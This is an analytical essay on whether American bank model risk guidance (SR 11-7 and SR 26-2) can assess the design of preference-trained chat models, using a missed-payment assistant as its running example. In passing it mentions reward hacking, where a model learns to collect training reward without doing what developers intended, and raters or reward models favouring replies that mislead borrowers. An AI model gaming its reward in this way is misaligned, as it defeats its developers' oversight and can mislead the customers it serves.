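# Can Banking Model Risk Guidance Judge the Conceptual Soundness of Preference-Trained Models?

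## What bank model guidance asks and how preference training works

Model risk management is a bank's set of practices for limiting harm from models that are wrong or misused. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the loss a portfolio might suffer in a recession. Banks use these estimates to make loans, set prices and decide how much capital to hold, so a faulty model can cost a bank money for months before anyone notices. SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on model risk management for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. On April 17, 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2.

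Both documents deal at length with validation, the review of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. Part of that review covers what supervisors call conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design rather than its results. Evidence has to justify the design, the assumptions, the selection of data and how the developers built the model.

Preference-trained models came to banking later, from AI laboratories. They are usually language models, which are programs that write text. Developers showed human raters two or more answers to the same question, recorded which answer each rater judged better, and adjusted the model to produce answers more like the favoured ones. The question is whether banks can use checks developed for default models to assess models trained this way. Possible answers include leaving such models outside the guidance, applying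 its principles anyway, validating each use instead of the design, and concluding that nobody can show the design to be sound. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or take actions). The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for these systems.

### Why banks validate: the example of a default model

Lenders have used models for decades to estimate things like how likely a loan applicant is to stop paying within twelve months. In a bulletin on credit scoring that was in effect until April 2026, the OCC (1997) described application scores, which rank applicants using the bank's own definition of good and bad accounts, and collection scores, which help a bank find the accounts it is more likely to collect.

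The developers of a default model start from a theory of why people stop paying, such as that their debts outgrow their income or they lose a job and have no savings, and choose variables to match. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) draw on more than a decade of managing model risk under SR 11-7. They recommend variables with a plain meaning, such as the ratio of debt to income, over raw financial data. They also favour variables whose effect runs in one direction, such as income, where a higher value generally goes with a better credit score. Before any of this, they would have the validator check the data for problems such as missing incomes, which can distort the picture of a borrower's risk, and negative credit scores, which are typing errors.

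A validator can then challenge the model on theoretical grounds. For example, if the finished model assigns more risk to a borrower whose income rises while nothing else changes, the validator can point to the theory and ask the developers to explain the discrepancy.

After twelve months, the bank can compare the model's predictions with the number of borrowers who defaulted. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank should see about 400 defaults, and if defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 40 from that. Defaults do cluster, because a recession hits many households at once, so a careful validator allows a wider range. But 700 defaults would need explaining, even if the model's theory seemed sound.

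A bank may want a default model to rank borrowers by risk, to get the level of risk right, or both, and a model can rank well but get the level wrong. In slides for a workshop, the OCC (2006) illustrated a common test of ranking, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The validator sorts past borrowers by score, calculates the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters below each score, and takes the widest gap between the two shares, which was 26.5 percentage points in the OCC's example. The OCC warned that the test does not compare predicted values with actual ones, so it will not necessarily identify the model that best predicts the probability of default.

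Other slides from the same OCC (2006) workshop dealt with borrowers who change over time. When the whole population shifts in one direction, the model's ranking of borrowers can stay the same while it overstates or understates everyone's odds of default by a similar amount. So even with default, one of the most clear-cut outcomes in banking, a validator has to decide what the model was supposed to get right.

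### What the agencies ask a bank to check

SR 11-7 set out its guidance in an attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The two agencies attributed model risk to fundamental errors in a model and to the misuse of models, including sound ones. They named three elements of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. They based all three on a principle they called effective challenge.

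The 2011 attachment covered conceptual soundness in five paragraphs. Validators were to review the documents and empirical evidence behind "the methods used and variables selected for the model", a phrase that fits a loan-default model exactly. The developers' judgement had to be "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice". The agencies also wanted a comparison with alternative theories, an assessment of the key assumptions, and data "reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or market conditions". A bank that built its default model on salaried homeowners and now lends to freelancers would have a problem with that last requirement even if no freelancer had missed a payment. Banks were also to run sensitivity analysis where it suited the model, changing an input slightly and checking that the output moved by a sensible amount.

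The agencies use the term "developmental evidence" for the papers and test results that support such choices. Developers produce it while building the model, and the validator assesses it afterwards.

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers the same ground in three sentences. Under it, validators assess and document the model's design, its construction and the tests run during development. Design includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". The duty to weigh the "quality and extent of developmental evidence" is almost unchanged from the 2011 guidance.

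The agencies also dropped from the passage any reference to published research and industry practice, along with the choice of variables, the comparison with alternative theories, the requirement of representative data, and sensitivity analysis. Weaker versions of some of these remain elsewhere in the document. The tests that developers may run include comparing alternative assumptions and methods and critically assessing the quality and relevance of data.

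In 2026 the agencies added alternatives to evaluating a model's theory. They wrote that evaluating "theoretical construction may be important for some models", but that for other models different assessments "may be more practical". Their two examples were interpretability measures, which help people see how a model arrives at its output, and benchmarking, which compares a model with other models. In 2011 the agencies had treated benchmarking mainly as part of ongoing monitoring, and had cautioned that a close match with the benchmark counts in a model's favour but should not give the bank "a false degree of comfort". The 2026 document presents benchmarking as a possible substitute for evaluating theory and omits the caution.

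This loosens the standard considerably. Under the 2011 wording, a model with no stated theory had a gap in its documentation. Since April 2026, a bank can fill that gap with other kinds of evidence, at least for models in scope. The agencies probably had machine-learning models for credit and fraud in mind. They did not address whether the same latitude would help anyone judge a preference-trained chat model, so any answer must be inferred from guidance they wrote for another purpose.

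The guidance on outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, changed in a similar way. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC gave most space to back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used. They considered good results on a holdout sample, meaning data that the developers set aside while fitting the model, an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing. For models with long horizons they also wanted early-warning measures, but not as a replacement for comparing forecasts with actual outcomes. Under SR 26-2, testing during development is itself a form of outcomes analysis, and back-testing is an example of another.

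The revised guidance still states, in nearly the same words, that when a model relies on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgement. This may apply to preference training, because a rater who picks the better of two answers is exercising judgement, though not always expert judgement. If the guidance does extend that far, which is an inference, a validator should look for some later fact that shows whether the raters picked well.

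Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still works as products, clients and markets change. The 2011 version was again more specific. Banks were to check that data feeds stayed accurate and that nobody could alter the code without approval. They were also to study overrides, where staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. If loan officers often overrule a model that predicts defaults, or if their overrides keep improving on it, the model probably needs rebuilding. SR 26-2 has no passage on overrides. It also drops the duty to review every model at least once a year, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

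In SR 26-2, effective challenge means critical analysis by objective experts who have the skill to find fault with a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. The 2011 guidance used the terms incentives, competence and influence, which mean much the same. It went further on how to secure independence, and Sullivan & Cromwell give the example of tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. For a default model, effective challenge might come from someone who did not build the model, thinks one of its variables is a mistake, and has enough rank to stop the launch until the developers deal with it.

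That picture assumes that the model's developers work at the bank. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that bought a model was expected to "require the vendor to provide developmental evidence", find out what data the vendor had used, and judge how closely those data represented the bank's own situation. It was also expected to plan for the vendor withdrawing the model. The vendor section of the document attached to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology that it would have for a model of its own. Sound practice still includes "developing an understanding of the vendor model", including its conceptual soundness and development data. A bank that customises the model should document and justify the changes. The agencies leave it to the bank to work out how to understand development data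 that it has never seen.

SR 26-2 is not binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote says the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but say it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually numerous or complex models. The cover letter of the older guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), addressed every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, with adjustments for size and complexity. Sullivan & Cromwell note that SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations" and left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

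The position may change again. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issuing the new text, that a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI would follow. For now, a bank that holds a chat model to these standards does so to find out whether the model is any good.

### From raters' choices to a model's behaviour

A bank might license a chat model from a vendor to answer borrowers who have missed a payment. When a borrower writes that they lost their job and cannot pay this month, the assistant explains the late fee, describes the bank's hardship plans and passes the case to staff if the borrower asks for something only staff can grant. This is an ordinary case, since customer service is among the uses of AI for which the OCC wrote its examiners' framework. Both the bank and the borrower see the assistant's sentences, not a probability.

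The developer trained the model behind the assistant in stages. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to behave well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of raters' judgements, explains that a pretrained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including the harmful and biased ones. Given a question about a missed payment, it might continue in the style of an online forum and give bad advice.

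Next, people write good responses to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls these "human-written ideal responses". For the assistant, somebody might write an example reply to the borrower who lost their job, stating the fee, when it is due, and whom to call.

Training on examples has limits. Many qualities that people want in an answer, surely including tact towards a borrower in trouble, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as rules. So the developer has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asks a rater to pick the best. The records of those choices are the preference data. Suppose one answer tells the borrower not to worry, because the bank will be understanding, and the other states the fee and gives the number of the hardship team. One rater picks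 the first for its warmth and another picks the second. In its simplest form, the record contains only the choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a weakness of paired comparisons, because they may hide how strongly a rater felt. The statistical survey treats preference data as noisy and potentially different from one person to the next.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer fits another model, the reward model, to predict what they would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that raters would be more likely to favour. A bank's validators would find one aspect familiar, since the reward model is a statistical fit to past cases and they could test it on comparisons that the developer had held back. But unlike a default model, which predicts whether a borrower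 will pay, a reward model predicts which answer a rater will like, and a rater can like an answer that misleads the borrower.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to the version they started from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, as the landmark case. People preferred answers from models trained this way to answers from much larger models guided only by a prompt.

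Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result in fewer steps. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, explains that methods of this family adjust the language model directly on the preference data, without building a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, the developer makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Both DPO and training with a reward model depend on mathematical assumptions about how people choose. DPO leaves a validator less to examine because there is no scoring model between the preference data and the finished model.

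In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep revising the preference data, reward models, safety policies and evaluation prompts, although diagrams of this process suggest a single pass. The 2011 guidance called for banks to re-examine developmental evidence whenever a model changed materially, but a vendor that retrains its chat model every few months could make such a change without the bank noticing.

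Human raters are also no longer the only source of feedback, and for some work they are not the main one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift beyond human labels towards feedback that AI systems generate. A language model, known as an LLM judge, grades the answers in the rater's place. Some developers have the judge apply written principles, so part of what once came from raters' instincts now comes from a document that a validator could at least read, if the vendor shares it. AI feedback is cheap to produce in bulk, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may inherit the biases of its judge.

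Developers now also train models heavily on tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a math problem or writing code that passes tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, credits preference tuning with giving a model "taste" and reports that developers often skip it when they train models for reasoning or for work as agents. The survey of foundation models connects automatic checking with reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

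Human preference is therefore one of several training signals in a model of late 2026, and a bank may be unable to tell how much it contributed. The mix probably matters a good deal for the missed-payment assistant. A program can check whether the assistant quoted the right late fee, but not whether its reply to someone who has just lost a job was suitably frank or kind. Preferences, from people or from an LLM judge, are likely to have the most influence on replies of that second kind. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a result measured on a bank's assistant.

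### The same checks on both models

The table applies each check to the default model and then to the assistant. The right-hand column is also an inference, because neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 mentions preference training.

| Check | Default model | Missed-payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Does a theory of default support the variables? Do the data resemble the bank's borrowers? | What evidence supports the choice of raters, their instructions and the training method? Do the answers they compared resemble talk about missed payments? |
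| Outcomes analysis | Did about as many borrowers default as the model predicted? | Were its statements about fees and plans correct? What did borrowers do next, and did the answer have anything to do with it? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Have the borrowers or the economy changed? How often do loan officers overrule the model? | Has the vendor retrained the model? Do borrowers bring new problems? How often do staff have to correct an answer? |
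| Effective challenge | Can an independent expert make the developers change the model? | Can anyone at the bank make the vendor change the training, or can they only restrict the use? |

Monitoring is the easiest requirement to apply, because a bank can keep transcripts and read them. Challenge applies only in part, because the bank's experts can switch the assistant off or forbid it to discuss hardship plans, but they have no authority over the people who trained it.

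For an assistant, outcomes analysis can mean checking its statements or tracking what later happens to borrowers. Staff can check a statement about a late fee against the account on the same day. If a borrower receives an accurate and considerate answer but defaults three months later, the bank has one more case to compare with the forecast of the model that predicts defaults. The same case is weak evidence about the assistant, because the borrower may simply have had no money.

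## The case for leaving these models outside the guidance

SR 26-2 does not apply to the missed-payment assistant, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote. Supporters of the exclusion, who do not claim that chat models are harmless, argue that supervisors wrote the guidance for another kind of model, and that banks spent time stretching it to cover chat models but learned little.

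### What footnote 3 excludes

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance in footnote 3, which is attached to their definition of a model. They give the reason that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

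The agencies say they exclude these systems only because they are novel and changing quickly. They do not say that the systems carry little risk or that nobody can validate them, and they still call them models. They also do not define "generative" or "agentic". Chat models will not be novel forever, but the agencies set no date or test for ending the exclusion.

The exclusion also fits poorly with the rest of the document. The agencies write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. A chat model would rank near the top for inherent risk, because it has billions of adjustable values and its developers shaped it partly with the judgements of raters unknown to the bank. The agencies also consider a model's purpose and how much depends on it, so a bank could still rate the overall risk as low if staff used the model only to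 tidy up internal memos. A low rating would be harder to justify for an assistant that tells borrowers in difficulty what they owe.

Footnote 3 therefore gives the bank a task but no method for doing it. Its wording allows a bank to apply every check in SR 26-2 to its assistant, or to decide that evidence about the design is unnecessary and rely on staff to review the replies.

### Bowman and the bank lobby

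Ten days after the agencies issued SR 26-2, Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion at a meeting of financial regulators. In the speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, published on May 1, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had expanded the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" and applied it in unintended ways. Bowman said that the new version covers traditional models and "basic AI applications", and that other risk-management practices should support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. These were Bowman's personal views, not the Board's. Bowman also asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, but did not answer the question.

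The 2011 text partly supports this history. The agencies wrote it for a broad purpose, calling it "comprehensive guidance for banks on effective model risk management" (FDIC, 2024). But their definition of a model required a quantitative output, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. A paragraph about hardship plans is not one, so supervisors who applied the 2011 guidance to a chat assistant were extending it. A validator could reply that a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, but the bank uses the words, not the probabilities.

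The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, had pressed for a change in an October 2025 letter to the White House's science and technology office. It wrote that the 2011 guidance was designed for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, and that banks used such models to calculate capital and liquidity. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025), the group said that applying the guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months.

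Nine months is the longest delay, not the typical one, and the figure comes from an organisation that wanted the guidance narrowed. A delay also doesn't show that the review was wasted. Nine months would be reasonable if the review found that an assistant misinforms borrowers, but far too long for approving a tool that summarises meetings. Still, the complaint is a strong one for chat models in particular, because if a vendor retrains its model every few months, the bank's validators may finish their report on a version that no longer exists.

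The argument about determinism is weaker. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) called traditional validation "ineffective for probabilistic AI models". A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might quote a borrower the right fee in the morning and the wrong one in the afternoon. But a validator can measure how often it makes this mistake. Suppose staff ask the assistant the same question about late fees 500 times and it quotes the wrong fee 10 times. The observed error rate is 2%, and allowing for chance, the true rate probably lies between 1% and 4%. Banks already validate other models that depend on random draws, such as simulations of trading losses. A developer can also turn off most of the randomness, but that would not make the design easier to justify.

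The two trade groups make a stronger argument when they agree with the Financial Stability Board that generative systems have a range of acceptable outputs and often no single correct one. They do not mention preference training, so applying the point to it is an inference, but a close one, because developers use raters for just this kind of question. Several replies to a borrower who has just lost a job might be acceptable, and a validator cannot grade them the way one grades a forecast of default.

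In 2025, the Bank Policy Institute requested a narrower exclusion than the one the agencies adopted. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, the group wanted regulators to remove low-risk and advisory AI tools from automatic coverage and to adopt "adaptive controls" for generative and agentic AI. PYMNTS lists productivity assistants, natural-language search and cybersecurity monitoring among its examples. An assistant that talks to borrowers about missed payments is a different sort of tool, but the agencies excluded it too because they based the exclusion on technology, not risk.

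The Bank Policy Institute had previously warned against drawing distinctions based on technology. In *BPI Comments on the Uses, Opportunities and Risks of AI* (2024), it told the Treasury that banks' risk frameworks were technology-neutral, that banks had applied them effectively to AI, and that model risk management requirements covered all bank processes, with or without AI. Fourteen months later, it considered the 2011 guidance the wrong framework for non-deterministic AI. The change may reflect its members' experience in between, as generative tools spread and examiners asked about them. It suggests that the group objected less to the principles than to how supervisors applied them.

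Another trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), made a milder request in the same White House consultation. It asked the government to clarify how existing model risk guidance applies to AI and to promote a risk-based approach.

### A reward model may be in scope when the chat model is not

RLHF uses a reward model to train a chat model. The chat model is plainly generative, but the reward model only takes in text and returns a number, so it may fall under the guidance while the chat model does not. This is an inference from the wording of SR 26-2, which does not mention reward models.

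Under SR 26-2, a model must be complex, rest on a theory from statistics, economics or finance, and turn data into quantitative estimates. Reward models easily meet the complexity condition, because developers usually make them from language models by changing the final stage to produce a single score instead of the next word.

The theory is usually the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then:

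chance that the rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. This is a statistical theory by any ordinary standard, and many default models use the same logistic curve to turn a borrower's score into a probability.

It is less clear whether the output counts as a quantitative estimate. A single score has no unit, and adding ten points to every score would not change how the answers compare. But the difference between two scores gives an estimated probability that raters will prefer one answer to the other. A validator can compare that estimate with choices that the developer held back. Suppose the validator marks the higher-scoring answer in each of 1,000 pairs before looking at the raters' choices, and the reward model gives each marked answer a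 73% chance of being chosen. Raters should then have chosen about 730 of the marked answers.

The remaining question is whether a reward model is "generative". The Bank Policy Institute's 2024 letter quotes a definition from a since-revoked executive order by President Biden, under which generative models imitate their input data to "generate derived synthetic content". A reward model produces no such content, so it is in scope if "generative" refers to what a model produces, which is the more natural reading. The word could instead refer to a model's origin, since the developer built the reward model from a language model. But that reading would also exempt a fraud detector that a bank built from a language model, which the agencies probably did not intend.

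In practice this matters mainly when the bank runs or trains the reward model itself. Usually the vendor keeps the model, and the bank never sees a score. The agencies extend their guidance to purchased "data, parameter values, or complete models", but it is hard to say that a bank has purchased a reward model that stays with the vendor. The argument for coverage is much stronger if the bank has its hardship staff compare replies and fits its own reward model to their choices. It is stronger still if the assistant drafts five replies to each borrower and the bank's software sends the one with the highest score, because a statistical model's output then determines what the borrower reads.

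Small differences in method would then change what the guidance covers. Suppose two banks collect identical comparisons and end up with assistants that behave the same way, so the choice of method makes no difference to borrowers. If one bank fitted a reward model and the other used DPO, which needs no separate reward model, only the first has something to validate under SR 26-2. An LLM judge that writes its grades as text is probably outside the guidance too, though it serves the same purpose as a reward model.

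The bank would also learn little from validating the reward model alone. The model might predict the raters' choices almost perfectly even if the raters preferred misleading replies. The bank would then have a favorable report on a component that borrowers never deal with, but no report on the assistant they use. Supporters of the exclusion could reasonably treat the reward model as a tool for building an excluded system, and exclude it too. That would be simpler, but the agencies would have to add this exclusion to the footnote.

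### Objections and replies

An assistant that quotes the wrong late fee misleads the borrower whether or not SR 26-2 covers it. American Banker's June 2026 opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this objection: "The footnote is not a reprieve." It warns that auditors already trace data from generative tools through credit models into the reserves a bank holds against expected loan losses.

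Under SR 26-2, the quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk, and dependencies among models are part of the bank's total model risk. If a chat model reads borrowers' letters and passes a "hardship" flag to the default model, whoever validates the default model has to ask how reliable the flag is. The exclusion is therefore easier to defend for a chat model that writes to people than for one that supplies data to another model.

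A second American Banker piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out AI for themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, because few people had used such tools in 2021 and almost any number of later cases would be a large percentage increase.

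Supporters can accept that the risk remains and still defend the exclusion. The June opinion piece takes a similar position. It calls full validation before deployment "nearly impossible", because vendors keep updating their models and staff keep finding new uses for them, and it recommends that banks monitor where the output goes. It also warns of the danger of doing without AI, since criminals will use it against banks without waiting for validation. The two trade groups describe banks that set measures and risk limits for each use and then track them. This is a serious reply, but it concerns how a bank controls a model and leaves open whether the model's design is sound.

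A more practical objection is that examiners ask about AI anyway. In June 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OCC and Federal Reserve supervisors were asking banks about client data, vendors and subcontractors, and whether a bank could shut an AI system down. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top American regulators wanted to know about Chinese-developed technology and the use of AI agents in cyber defence.

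State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. Later that month Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely, even without federal rules on AI. The OCC published its own examiners' framework in November. A bank that stopped documenting its assistant in April might therefore need the missing records by the end of the year.

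Supporters of the exclusion can reply that asking a question is different from demanding a validation report. Reuters's sources said the June questions were meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI. The federal questions in these two news reports concern access to data, outside suppliers and the bank's ability to stay in control. None concerns how a vendor trained its model, whose preferences it used, or what evidence supports the design. The exclusion may therefore have done what its supporters wanted, with examiners focusing on matters other than conceptual soundness, but examinations are confidential, and two news reports are not enough to establish this.

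Some senior model risk executives at American banks opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call to repeal the 2011 guidance, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. They wanted consistent supervision and audit. They also had an interest in the outcome, since the guidance gave their departments much of their authority. But at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, were validating generative tools by default before April 2026, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. This makes it hard to argue that validation is impossible, though it does not show that the banks' reviews found the right problems.

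Politicians have also objected. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported in September that attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. That request bears on the exclusion only indirectly, since bringing chat models back into SR 26-2 would change little while the agencies promise not to criticise banks for departing from it.

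### The promised request for information

The agencies have left room to reconsider. In April the OCC wrote that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", which would invite comments from banks, vendors and the public and could lead to new guidance. On July 22, 2026, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers still described the request as a plan, and there is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since. The OCC's one-sentence description covers model risk management in general and banks' use of generative AI, agentic AI and "AI-based models". It does not mention validation, and whether the request will include questions about it is unknown.

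## The case that the guidance's principles still apply

Footnote 3 excludes chat models from SR 26-2, but a bank still has to decide whether its missed-payment assistant is fit to talk to borrowers. It will want to know why the developers built the assistant as they did, what evidence they had and where the assistant goes wrong. People who think the principles still apply argue that a bank should ask these questions about any model, even if different models need different evidence.

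### The argument from the text of SR 26-2

The main support for this view is that the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies call interpretability measures and benchmarking "more practical" for some models than evaluating theory. They put these alternatives under the heading of conceptual soundness, which would make little sense if they believed only a model with a testable theory could be sound.

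Even without theory, a validator has to assess the design and the developmental evidence. The agencies write elsewhere that model development is "not purely a technical exercise" and involves significant subjectivity. They expect validation to identify a model's limitations and errors and to clarify its appropriate use, and they accept that material risk can remain even after a rigorous review. One interpretation of these passages is that a model is conceptually sound if its developers can justify their choices and state its limits, though the agencies never define soundness this way.

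A preference-trained model could in principle meet that standard, although this too is an inference. Suppose the developers of the missed-payment assistant document their work. They explain that they chose former hardship staff as raters because most people cannot tell whether a reply describes a repayment plan correctly. They told the raters to reject any reply that left out a fee, even if it was kind. They trained one version with a reward model and another with DPO, and kept the version that did better on conversations they had kept out of training. They also note that the assistant makes mistakes when a borrower asks about two loans at once.

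A validator can challenge all of this without a theory of language. For example, former hardship staff may be used to defending the bank's fees and may prefer replies that discourage complaints. The validator could ask the developers to have a debt adviser judge some of the same replies and see how often the adviser disagrees with the staff. A validator would question the choice of variables in a default model in much the same way.

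Two other passages in SR 26-2 fit chat models well. The agencies advise banks to consider extra analysis when extending a model beyond its original application, as a bank does when it uses a vendor's general-purpose chat model to answer borrowers in arrears. The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. That would ease the trade groups' complaint about months of delay, since a bank could start by having the assistant answer questions about branch opening hours while the review continued.

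The argument is weak where it relies on the word "practical". The agencies wrote that the alternatives may be easier to carry out for some models, but not that they would reveal as much as a good theory does. The wording can't settle whether they reveal enough about a preference-trained model; that requires technical evidence.

### Bought models and expert judgement

Banks already validate vendor models whose workings they cannot fully see, and the agencies write in SR 26-2 that the principles "remain applicable" to these models. The agencies also allow outside parties to do the validation. A vendor that would never send its preference data to hundreds of banks might let one independent reviewer examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and report to all the banks. This would be a natural extension of existing practice, though the agencies do not propose it for chat models.

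Banks also validate models that rest on expert judgement. For example, a bank that lends to forty shipping companies and has seen only two default in ten years has far too few defaults to fit a statistical model, so experienced credit officers decide how much weight to give to a company's debts, the age of its fleet and the quality of its managers. A validator can ask who the officers were, why they chose those weights, and whether companies with poor ratings later ran into financial trouble. Supporters can argue that if banks can validate a model based on the opinions of a few credit officers, they should be able to validate one based on the opinions of raters.

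Neither precedent fits the assistant exactly. A bank that buys a credit score from a vendor cannot see how the vendor calculated it, but can compare the score with its own borrowers' defaults a year later. The assistant's replies have no such obvious test. The credit officers work at the bank, can explain their reasoning, and are all trying to judge whether a company will repay. A vendor may use thousands of raters whom the bank will never meet, and many of them leave no record except which answer they picked. They may also disagree about what makes an answer good. The precedents therefore show that a bank can validate a model without a complete theory or full access to it, but not that it can do so when the experts are anonymous and nobody has settled what they were judging.

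### Who holds this view

The clearest statement from the industry came in October 2025, before SR 26-2, when the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, wrote to the White House that the 2011 guidance "contains the right foundational building blocks" for managing the risks of models, including AI. It noted that the OCC had already written in a 2021 handbook that AI tools may fall within the guidance. It also wanted regulators to extend the same principles to nonbank lenders. Its members compete with those lenders and so had an interest in the request, but the association probably would not have made it if it thought the principles were useless.

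The association's support came with reservations. It wanted the agencies to confirm that some forms of AI are not models, and it argued that the lowest-risk models do not need independent review before deployment. It also asked examiners to focus on a model's actual risks rather than on whether a bank had reproduced every detail of a control framework. That request is reasonable, but an examiner who followed it could easily skip examining how the model was designed.

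The association was more demanding about vendors. It reported that banks struggle to obtain "even a portion" of the information the 2011 guidance called for, particularly when a small or mid-sized bank deals with a large AI company. Regulators have legal power to examine the work that outside firms do for banks, and the association wanted them to use it more often against vendors that refuse to share what banks need. Banks might then get the records they need to assess conceptual soundness.

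Two opinion pieces from 2026 also support this view, though less directly. Chris Stanley, who wrote the June American Banker article that called footnote 3 no reprieve, argues that existing risk management expectations still apply to generative AI. Stanley reduces them to knowing the risk, where a model's output goes and who is accountable. None of these concerns the model's design, and Stanley thinks traditional validation before deployment is close to impossible for such tools. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, says examiners have tools to check that AI operates safely. But a system can operate safely because staff catch its mistakes, so Harker, like Stanley, does not go as far as saying that anyone can judge the design.

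### Supervisors in the United States and abroad

The OCC moved some way towards this position in November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin's title is the term the agency now uses for AI, following an executive order. In the framework, the OCC tells examiners that its points on AI "supplement existing model risk management" and other established practices. One of the sixteen components is called "Model Risk Management Extensions". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that the OCC considers that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences of a use, how fast the model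 changes, how much its answers vary, and how far the bank relies on a vendor.

"May be instructive" is weak wording, and Morrison Foerster stress that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But seven months after the OCC joined the other agencies in excluding chat models from SR 26-2, it told its examiners that some of the same principles could help when they look at these models, though it could have told them to ignore model risk management.

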